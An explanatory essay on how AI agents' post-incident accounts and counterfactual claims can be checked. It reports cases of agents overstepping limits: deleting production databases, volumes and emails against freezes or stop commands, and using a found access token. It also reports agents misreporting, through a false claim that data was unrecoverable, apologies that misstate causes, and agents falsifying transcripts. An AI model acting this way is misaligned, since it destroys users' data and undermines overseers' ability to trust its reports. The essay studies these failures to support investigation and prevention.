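# How an AI agent should account for what it could have done differently after an incident

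## What an agent is asked to explain after an incident

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, reads the results and chooses what to do next, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. An incident is an event in which those actions cause harm, or nearly do. The people affected usually begin by asking the agent about it, and the agent writes an account of what it did, why it did it, and what else it could have done. These accounts are full of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. People use these claims to decide how to prevent the next incident and whether the damage from this one is worth trying to undo.

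In July 2025 an agent wrongly claimed that damage it had caused could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent nevertheless wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and it worked, according to posts reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

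Strictly speaking, the agent's claim about the rollback was a forecast, since Lemkin could still try it. The case is so clear because he tested the claim almost at once, while most claims about untried actions stay untested.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its wrong answer or not known about the recovery options. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, favoured the second explanation. A one-click restore of the whole project existed, but the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Ignorance explains only part of the error. An agent with no information about database rollbacks could have written that it did not know whether they worked. This agent wrote that every version was gone, which was more than it could have observed.

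The same agent also wrote that it had made the deletion because it panicked when it saw empty query results. Lemkin could check its claim about the rollback by running one, but he had no comparable way to check whether it had panicked.

### How a model comes to write its account

A language model chooses each action based on its context, the text it has as input at that moment. According to documentation from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, this text includes the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, the results that tools have returned, and the definitions of the tools themselves. At each turn the model generates new text, which becomes part of the input for the next turn. The full sequence of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The surrounding software often records the trajectory in a log, which the agent does not write.

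When a user asks "why did you do that?", the model reads the history, with the question as its latest message, and writes a new account of what happened. It does not return to the moment of the deletion to examine it. Researchers have had to run experiments to test how much a model can add from knowledge of its own tendencies, but for the facts of a particular incident, it depends mostly on the record.

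That record may lack its most important part, the agent's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning when developers' code sends that reasoning back. If the code drops it, the conversation continues but the model does not see the missing blocks, according to Anthropic's support pages. Anthropic's models differ in whether old reasoning stays in the context. So an agent may see its own commands but not the reasoning that led to them. It then has to infer an explanation from the commands, much as an outsider would from the same transcript.

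An agent questioned in a new session may have no record of the incident. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote of long-running agents, "Each new session begins with no memory of what came before." A rollback can also remove the record. A description of Replit's rollback, quoted by The Stack, lists the AI conversation among the things it reverts. If a user restores the database this way before questioning the agent, the agent might no longer have the incident in its context.

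An agent can also misread a complete record. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case from the same month as Lemkin's, in which a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and moved the files, one by one, to a destination that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty, and declared this stage of the work complete. An account written at that point would have been entirely false, though sincere in whatever sense the word applies to a model.

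The hidden state is the set of facts that affect the outcome but that the agent did not observe. Replit's working restore function was hidden state for Lemkin's agent. The missing folder in the Gemini case is harder to classify. If the failed command returned an error message, the agent had the fact in its context and misread it. If the command failed silently, the fact was hidden. An investigator needs the log to determine which happened, and the two failures need different remedies.

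### What an apology establishes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails in bulk. Afterwards Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction to take no action until she approved. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent also apologised and said it would not happen again.

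Yue's own explanation, which Willison (2026) reposted, is hard to reconcile with this confession. When a conversation grows too long for the context, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. If so, the rule was no longer in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, and "I violated it" wrongly implies that the agent knowingly defied the rule. "I remember" is also weak evidence that the agent remembered the rule, because Yue's question restated it and a model could write that answer from the question alone.

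Compaction does not fully explain the incident either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes that explanation to Yue and also records her repeated commands to stop. The screenshot that Willison described shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent went on issuing commands. The loss of an earlier instruction cannot explain why the agent continued after she sent these messages. They may not have reached the model's context yet, or the model may have received them and carried on, and the apology does not show which happened.

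A longer confession followed in April. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, published it in full in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system). It hit a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single call. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, and the backups that Crane could see were deleted too.

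Crane presents the agent's reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". The reply's sentences differ greatly in what could support them, so each is worth examining separately.

The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation before running the command. Anyone with the log can check both claims. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That claim is about its reasoning at the time, so the place to look for support is any reasoning it wrote out before the call. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because the agent opened its reply by quoting a rule against guessing and then confessed to guessing. The confession may be accurate, but a model with that rule and an angry user's message in its context could have written the same words whatever the actual cause.

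The agent also said it should have asked first or found a solution that destroyed nothing. These are real alternatives, but the agent didn't say what would have happened if it had taken them. It called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", but by 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane had heard that Railway had recovered the data, according to a message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

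The agent had fair grounds for that mistake. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the programming interface, which the agent used. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups for every customer, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable on screen. Crane did not know they could be recovered, and after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him. The documentation would also have misled the agent, since according to the line Crane quotes from it, wiping a volume deletes all backups. An agent that had read it might well have left the volume alone, but it would not have learned whether the data could be recovered.

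Shorter apologies give investigators even less information. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus, then blamed "my own carelessness"; the professor recovered the files through Dropbox. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and replied "Sorry, typo". Carelessness, typos and panic are familiar human lapses, but naming them doesn't identify the fact that the agent lacked or misread. Sometimes the agent apologizes because the user told it to. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* points out that Lemkin had asked the Replit agent to write a grovelling letter to Replit's support staff.

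The best of these messages made the fewest claims. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) describes a developer whose Claude Code agent had been rebuilding a test environment containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to live files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were due to be deleted anyway and 48,218 were live, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The message was true and useful, and it didn't theorize about the agent's character.

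### Four questions

A request to explain an incident usually runs together four questions:

1. What happened?
2. Why did the agent act as it did?
3. What would the agent have done had its information been different?
4. What would have followed had the agent acted differently?

An investigator can settle most of what happened from the log, and should prefer the log to the agent's account wherever they conflict. The reasons for an action are harder to establish. The best evidence dates from before the action and includes the context at that step, the chain of thought if anyone kept it, and any comments the agent wrote in its commands. One of OpenClaw's commands included a comment about trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. That comment is better evidence of what the agent was trying to do than anything it wrote after Yue became upset.

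The remaining two questions are both counterfactual and easy to confuse. One is what the agent would have done with different information, which is a question about the model. Models choose partly by chance, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs, and the answer is a frequency. An investigator can estimate it by resampling, which means taking the context from just before the action, changing one thing in it, and sampling the model's next action many times. For OpenClaw, that would mean putting Yue's instruction back into the context and counting how often the agent still deletes emails without asking. This requires only the model and the text, not a real inbox.

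The consequences of a different action depend on the systems around the model. Resampling the PocketOS agent many times would not show whether Railway kept off-site backups. Finding that out requires asking Railway, inspecting the storage system, or restoring the situation before the deletion and trying the other action. An agent may be able to describe its own tendencies well but have little basis for describing what a hosting company stores. The reverse can also be true if the documentation is good and the model's choices are erratic.

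### An invented example: the deleted volume

The following invented case resembles the PocketOS deletion but is simpler, so that readers can follow a single uncertain fact throughout.

A user asks an agent to fix a failed attempt to install a new version of a program on a test system. The agent finds a storage volume, mistakes it for a leftover test copy, and deletes it. The live service was using that volume, so the service goes down and loses its data.

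The agent could have taken three other actions with the tools and permissions it had. It could have checked the volume's labels (short tags that state which environment a volume belongs to), asked the user, or copied the volume before deleting it.

The agent never checked the volume's label, so nothing in its context shows whether the label was up to date. If it was, it read "production", and checking it would have clearly warned the agent. But if somebody had created the volume for testing, later switched production over to it, and never changed the label, it read "test", and checking it would have made the agent more confident in its mistake.

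The other two alternatives depend less on the labels. Asking the user would have helped if the user knew what the volume was for, but a user who only glanced at the label would have repeated any error in it. A copy would have preserved the data whether or not the label was correct, but the service would still have gone down because production would have lost the volume it was using.

Suppose the agent writes: "I deleted the volume without checking its labels. If I had checked, production would not have been affected. I am sorry." An engineer can quickly confirm the first sentence from the log. The second sounds equally factual, but it assumes, without saying so, that the labels were up to date and that the agent would have stopped on reading "production". The storage system's change history might show whether the labels were up to date. To find out whether the agent would have stopped, someone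 would have to run the model more than once with the label's text in its context.

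## Establishing what the agent knew and what it could have done

To run that test, an investigator picks a decision point, which is a step where the agent could have acted differently with what it knew at the time. The investigator then rebuilds the situation at that step, including the text the model had received just before it acted. In the example, the decision point is the step where the agent issued the command to delete the volume.

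### Rebuilding one decision point

Five things define the situation. For the deleted volume, an investigator might fill them in like this:

| What to establish | Where to look | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The full input to the model at that step | Results that name the volume, but not its label |
| Tools and permissions | The tool definitions, and the storage service's access settings | Commands to inspect, copy and delete volumes; a way to message the user |
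| Instructions in force | Standing instructions and user messages still in the context | "Fix the failed installation on the test system"; nothing about volumes |
| Time | Timestamps in the log and in the storage service's records | The user had last replied ten minutes before the deletion |
| Model version | The identifier and settings in each request | Needed to run the same model again |

The context is easy to get wrong, because the conversation on a user's screen is not the input the model received. Scaffolding, the software between the model and its tools, assembles that input and may leave things out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages.

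A list of the permissions an operator deliberately gave an agent may also be incomplete. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, which such a list could have omitted. Timestamps help establish the order of events, such as whether Yue's "STOP" reached the model before its next command, which remained unclear in the OpenClaw case. A model's name is not enough to identify it, because developers can change a model without renaming it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name and made it noticeably more flattering.

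Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, borrowing from methods that aviation investigators use for human error. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the task and include how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or executing. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

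A single incident can have causes in all three groups. For the deleted volume, scaffolding that allowed a destructive command without confirmation would be a system factor, and an out-of-date label would be a contextual one. The agent failed to check the label (observation) and concluded from too little evidence that the volume was a leftover (understanding). If it had checked and found an outdated "test" label, its error would instead have been drawing a conclusion from misleading information, which a more careful agent might well have done too.

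Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools, so that they can tell such explanations apart. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model. The documentation should include the exact model version, a change history, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choices. The tool records should include any errors and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the deleted volume, a record of the tool's state would show what was on the label at the time, even though the agent never checked it.

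These records may not last. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. An investigator who arrives more than a month after the incident may find little beyond the agent's own account. Even when the agent's written reasoning survives, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

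### What a mid-run summary leaves out

During a long run, the agent's context at the decision point may no longer contain what the user wrote at the start. Compaction, which replaced the older part of OpenClaw's conversation with a summary, is now standard in agent software. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, includes the prompt it used, which requires the model to write a handoff summary "for another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The software then keeps the original task, the new summary, and the latest action with its result, and removes the rest. An instruction the user added halfway through stays in the context only if the summary includes it.

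When an agent's earlier work is summarised, the summary often omits rules the agent was given. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising instruction explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The model wrote each summary partly from the one before, so a lost rule stayed lost. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

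The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task. An agent can also recover the features by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the live database", which is the kind an investigator will ask about, may appear only in the conversation.

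In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a version of Yue's incident 100 times. An agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told to. Its context filled up and was compacted into a summary, and a scripted message then prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. No agent deleted anything before the summary, and 30 did so afterwards. The rule was missing from 75 of the summaries, and 28 of those 75 agents deleted emails (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it. Losing the rule therefore made an unapproved deletion much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. When the researchers restated the rule straight after the summary, 13 of 100 agents deleted emails anyway. Yue's explanation of her own case is therefore plausible, but showing that the instruction was missing would not be enough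 to prove it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that the violation rate across seven models rose from zero with the rule in context to 30% after a summary. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when a summary omitted it, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not rise if the rule was in the system message (the developer's standing instructions, which the software preserved), but they rose by 50 percentage points if the rule had come from the user.

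Estimates of how much information is lost when an agent's context is summarised vary widely. On average, the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the constraints planted in long conversations, while 81% survived in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. The models, the summarising instructions and the sources of the constraints all differed, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how much was lost in a particular run. An investigator needs the context as it stood before and after each summary. The agent cannot supply what is missing, because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect errors in a summary from the summarised context alone. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each summary. This didn't improve the agents' scores, but such a file would be very useful to an investigator, provided the agent could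 not edit it.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A log can correct a mistaken account only if the agent had no way of changing the log. An agent can damage logs by accident. It may delete a volume that they are stored on, and Replit's rollback reverted the conversation along with the data. Agents can also tamper with records. After OpenAI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR investigated with a Redwood Research employee. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

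The surrounding system should therefore write the log as events happen, to storage that the agent has no credentials for. Agents sometimes come across credentials while they work, so that storage is safest under a separate account that no token on the agent's machine can open. A record kept by someone else also helps. A storage company's request log, for example, would show the deletion of a volume even if the agent's transcript were lost or altered, and a mismatch between the two would be worth investigating.

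### The effect of knowing the outcome

Even if the record is perfect, the investigator reads it knowing how things turned out. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known experiments on how this knowledge affects judgment. Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of those groups. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

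Students who did not know who had won the war between the British and the Gurkhas gave the British, on average, a 34% chance of winning. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told of it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses seemed highly relevant to students who believed the British had won, but rather irrelevant to those who believed the Gurkhas had.

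Trying to disregard the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who had not heard the outcome would answer, and the reported outcomes gained 8.7 points. Neither gain differed significantly from the original 10.8 points.

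Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but guarding against it takes an investigator little effort.

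If the deleted volume had an ordinary name such as "data-2", someone who knows that the live service depended on it may now read "data" as a warning. To test this impression, an investigator can show the agent's context from before the deletion to an engineer who hasn't heard about the incident, and ask what the volume is probably for. The investigator can also ask the model the same question in a fresh session. This recreates Fischhoff's uninformed group, and it should work better than asking anyone to forget the outcome. The agent's own account lacks this protection because the agent writes it with the incident in its context. Fischhoff studied people, and a model might behave differently, but it would be rash to assume that models are immune to hindsight bias.

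### Whether "should have" explains anything

Some accident researchers object to this way of thinking. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that statements about what people could have done to prevent an accident explain nothing about why they did what they did, and let the investigator skip that harder question. Such statements also make a confusing situation look like a series of clear choices that somebody kept getting wrong, although the people involved may not have noticed that they were making a choice.

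Dekker gives the example of an airliner that turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 and crashed. The manufacturer afterwards listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning. Dekker argues that the list proves only that the information was physically available, and that whether the pilots could have noticed it depends on what else they were doing and what they expected to see. He recommends starting from the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and resources at the time, and asking why a particular action made sense. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals* applies the argument to software failures. If a team ignored an email alert, saying "they should have paid attention" leaves out the possibility that nine in ten such alerts require no action and the team had learned to ignore them.

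The objection is strong in the case of the deleted volume. Saying that the agent should have checked the label doesn't explain why it didn't. The installer's error message may have named that volume as the source of the conflict, or the agent may have already removed three genuine leftovers without trouble. Each cause would suggest a different fix, and an investigator who stopped at "should have" would find neither cause.

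An investigator can never recover everything a pilot saw, but may have an AI model's exact input. Dekker's distinction between available and noticed information still applies, since models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context. His starting principle, that people do what makes sense to them at the time, is harder to apply to agents. It summarises decades of research on people, whereas a model's output is partly random, and a deletion might be an unlikely sample with no rationale worth recovering. The complaint that hindsight turns events into neat forks is also somewhat weaker here, because an agent's run does consist of separate steps, and the model could have produced something else at each one.

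Dekker himself allows that counterfactuals may help people find ways to prevent future failures. Hopkins (2023) defends this use more fully in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, while defending the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, an accident happens only when several barriers fail at once. Each failure is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it. Hopkins argues that preventing accidents only requires learning how a past accident might have been prevented, not predicting the future. An accident has infinitely many but-for causes; for example, an injured worker would also have been safe if they had stayed home that day. The useful ones are those that someone can control.

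Dekker's argument about explaining an action and Hopkins's argument about preventing a repeat both seem right. An agent that explains the deletion by saying "I should have checked the label" has given a possible remedy instead of the reason it acted.

### Which alternatives count

If counterfactuals are for prevention, an account does not need every action that might have avoided the harm. Three tests follow from the arguments above:

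1. **The agent could have done it with the tools and permissions it had at that step.** This is Hopkins's requirement of control, applied to the agent.
2. **The agent could have chosen it on what it then knew.** The reason for taking the action has to be in the context at that step. Otherwise the alternative depends on hindsight.
3. **It is specific enough to carry out.** Somebody should be able to write down the command or the message. Dekker complains that investigators invoke "good airmanship" to account for whatever they have not otherwise explained, and an agent's promise to be more careful is no more informative.

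Stopping, asking and checking all count as actions, because the model could have done any of them at that step instead of issuing the deletion command. Stopping means ending the run and reporting what remains undone, and asking means sending a specific message and waiting for the answer.

The tests rule out much of what agents write after incidents. "If I had known it was the production volume" changes what the agent knew without specifying a different action. "If I had checked the label and seen that it read 'production'" includes the result of the check in the action, though the agent controlled only whether it looked. "If the storage service had asked for confirmation" describes something the service's owner could have done. It may be the best remedy and belongs in the investigation, but not on the list of things the agent could have done.

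The second test is the hardest to apply, because an agent can always check one more thing. If it were enough for the agent to know that it had not verified something, every check it skipped would pass. A reasonable standard is that the context gave a reason for this particular check, and that the reason was strong enough for what was at stake. A check easily meets that standard when the agent is about to permanently delete a volume whose purpose it has only guessed, but not when it is about to list a folder's contents. Investigators will sometimes disagree about cases in between. Passing the test does not mean that the model would probably have chosen the action, which has to be estimated by resampling.

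### The three alternatives to deleting the volume

Checking the label passes all three tests. The agent had a command for inspecting volumes. Its context showed that it had inferred the volume's purpose without any result confirming the inference. The action is a single command that includes the volume's identifier. An account should describe the action as "inspect the label before deleting" and leave out for now what the label would have read.

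Asking the user also passes, since the agent could send messages and the user had replied ten minutes earlier. If the user had gone to bed, the agent could still have asked, but the work would have had to wait until morning. The third test matters more here, because the wording of the question could change the answer. "May I delete the leftover test volume?" repeats the agent's mistake and encourages the user to say yes, while "What is this volume used for?" does neither. These are different alternatives, so an account should specify which question the agent could have asked.

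Copying the volume first requires permission to make copies and enough space to hold one, and the agent could check both in the storage service's settings. It had reason to make a copy if it knew that deletion was permanent and that its own judgment might be wrong, even if it didn't suspect that the volume was important. But "make a copy" is too vague, because some copies are deleted with the original, as happened at PocketOS to the backups Crane could see. The alternative that passes is a copy in separate storage that would survive the deletion.

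A fourth check, reading the storage system's change history, might have shown that production had moved to this volume. But if only administrators can read that history, the agent could not have done so.

### Judging the choice and the outcome separately

People find it hard to judge a decision without being swayed by its outcome. In five studies, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same effect.

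An investigator can avoid this by judging the choice from the agent's context when it decided, and the harm from what followed, including events the agent had no part in. Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data reduced the harm but did not make the agent's decision to delete the volume any better. An agent that deletes a volume without checking it needs the same correction whether the volume was a leftover and no damage was done, or the deletion took down a live service.

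In the invented case, the agent made a poor choice regardless of what was on the label, because it permanently deleted the volume on a guess it could have tested with one command. If the label was out of date, a second agent could have checked it, read "test" and deleted the volume. That agent would have made a better choice, even though it would have lost the same data.

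## Calculating what a different action would have led to

After listing the actions the agent could have taken, an investigator can estimate what each would have led to. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and from chance. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write each equation as X = f(PA, U). PA (short for "parents") is the set of variables that directly cause X, and U is everything else that affects it, including chance. Given a value for every U, the equations determine everything that happens.

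In each equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left, but not the reverse. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program. For example, a volume's label affects what an agent does after reading it, but changing what the agent does does not change the label. To represent a different action, an investigator replaces the equation for the agent's action and keeps all the others.

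A small model of the deleted volume needs four rules:

1. The label is accurate with probability 0.8 and stale (out of date) with probability 0.2.
2. If the agent checks the label, it holds back from deleting the volume with probability 0.9 when the label is accurate and 0.1 when it is stale.
3. The service loses its data if the agent deletes the volume, and keeps it otherwise.
4. When the delete tool runs, it gives no warning with probability 0.25 if the label is accurate and 1 if it is stale.

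The last rule describes a tool that looks up the label and prints a warning if it finds the word "production". The lookup fails a quarter of the time, and the tool never warns about a label that reads "test". Any warning appears alongside the confirmation, too late to stop the deletion.

These numbers are invented, but an investigator could estimate real ones. They could audit the company's volumes to find how many labels are accurate, resample the agent with each label's text in its context to find how often it holds back, and check the tool's error records to find how often the lookup fails.

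### Updating on what happened

When the agent checks, it still deletes the volume in 10% of cases where the label is accurate and 90% of cases where it is stale. Since 80% of labels are accurate and 20% are stale, the overall probability of loss after checking is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

That figure ignores a fact about this incident, which is that the tool gave no warning. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, has a method for taking such facts into account. It has three steps:

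1. Update beliefs about the hidden causes, using what happened. Pearl calls this abduction.
2. Replace the agent's action with the alternative.
3. Predict the outcome from the changed model and the updated beliefs.

| | Label accurate | Label stale |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the incident | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of no warning | 0.25 | 1 |
| The two multiplied | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the update | 0.5 | 0.5 |
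| Probability of loss if the agent checks | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The missing warning is four times as likely with a stale label as with an accurate one, so the probability that the label was accurate falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The investigator then supposes that the agent had checked the label before deleting. If the probability of loss after checking is 0.1 with an accurate label and 0.9 with a stale one, the overall probability of loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. Checking therefore had only an even chance of preventing the loss in this incident, although it looked like a good safeguard in general.

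How strongly the missing warning suggests a stale label depends on the tool. If the lookup never failed, the missing warning would prove that the label was stale, and the probability of loss would be 0.9. If the tool never printed warnings, the missing warning would not be evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.26. The loss is not evidence about the label either, because deleting the volume would have destroyed the data whatever the label read.

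The agent made its choice before the tool ran, so the missing warning helps only in estimating the outcome. The investigator uses it to learn about the label but does not carry it over into the imagined run, because an agent that checks and holds back never calls the delete tool, and the tool can't give a warning if it isn't called.

A company deciding whether all its agents should check labels would use 0.26, unless the incident has changed its estimate of how many labels are stale. The relevant figure for whether a check would have saved this volume is 0.50. The agent's sentence, "If I had checked, production would not have been affected", implies a zero probability that production would have been affected despite a check.

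An agent can write a plausible story about what would have happened if it had acted differently without updating its beliefs about the hidden factors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a simulated counterfactual that lacks well-calibrated beliefs about those factors "only conditional generation with causal language attached", and the same criticism applies to the agent's story.

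The update also cannot make up for a cause missing from the model. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed blood sugar and diabetes from the records and trained a treatment program on the rest. The program did worse than the simulated doctors, but it scored better than they did under a causal model learned from the same records. In about 10% of cases, the model's counterfactuals indicated that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the program. The full record of one such patient showed that the program would have mistakenly stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Similarly, a model of the deleted volume that left out stale labels would put the probability of loss after a check at 0.1, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

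### Chance in the agent's own choices

The label is one hidden cause, and randomness in the agent's output is another. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities. Suppose that resampling from the original context produces a deletion 60% of the time and a check 40% of the time. An engineer then adds a line to the context advising care with storage volumes, and deletions fall to 30%.

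With the line in place, agents will delete the volume in about 30% of future runs, since each run will have a fresh random draw. That figure doesn't give the probability that the line would have stopped this particular deletion, because the deletion is evidence about the draw that produced it. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes the volume if the number is below 0.6. Since the agent deleted it, the number was below 0.6. The added line lowers the threshold to 0.3, and half of the numbers below 0.6 are also below 0.3. With the draw held fixed, the line would therefore have prevented this deletion with probability 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a fresh draw.

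That answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into actions. Suppose that, with the line added, the agent instead deleted the volume on numbers above 0.7. Resampling would still produce deletions 30% of the time. But the number drawn in the incident was below 0.6, so the line would certainly have prevented this deletion.

Oberst and Sontag propose a standard way of making the draw, which works for any number of options. For each option i, which has probability pᵢ, the software draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). It then picks the option with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ. The noise values gᵢ follow a Gumbel distribution, and this "Gumbel-max" rule picks each option i with probability pᵢ. To answer a counterfactual question, an investigator draws many sets of noise values, keeps only those that would have produced the actual choice, and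 checks which option each remaining set picks under the new probabilities.

Gumbel-max models have a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different option can be chosen the second time only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the option originally chosen. With two options, this rule gives the same answer as the simple threshold, so the added line would have prevented the deletion with probability 0.5.

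Stability is an assumption that no data can confirm. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 happened. One model lays the outcomes along a line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Under this model, the alternative would have led to outcome 3. If the order is changed to 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to outcome 4. A Gumbel-max model gives outcome 2 again with a probability of about 0.77, and outcome 4 otherwise. All three models predict the same frequencies in every possible experiment.

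Oberst and Sontag reject outcome 3 as the answer because the alternative action made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Their argument is reasonable but rests on intuition. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) justifies the Gumbel rule mainly on the grounds that researchers have long used similar models of human choice.

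Operators can get around this problem with language models because they can choose how the sampler (the code that draws the tokens) works. They can build it to follow the Gumbel-max rule and record its random state. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues did this with two small open models in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh noise, it thanks the user for asking. With the original noise, it continues, "It is the color of lavender." On 2,000 real user questions, reusing the noise produced text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

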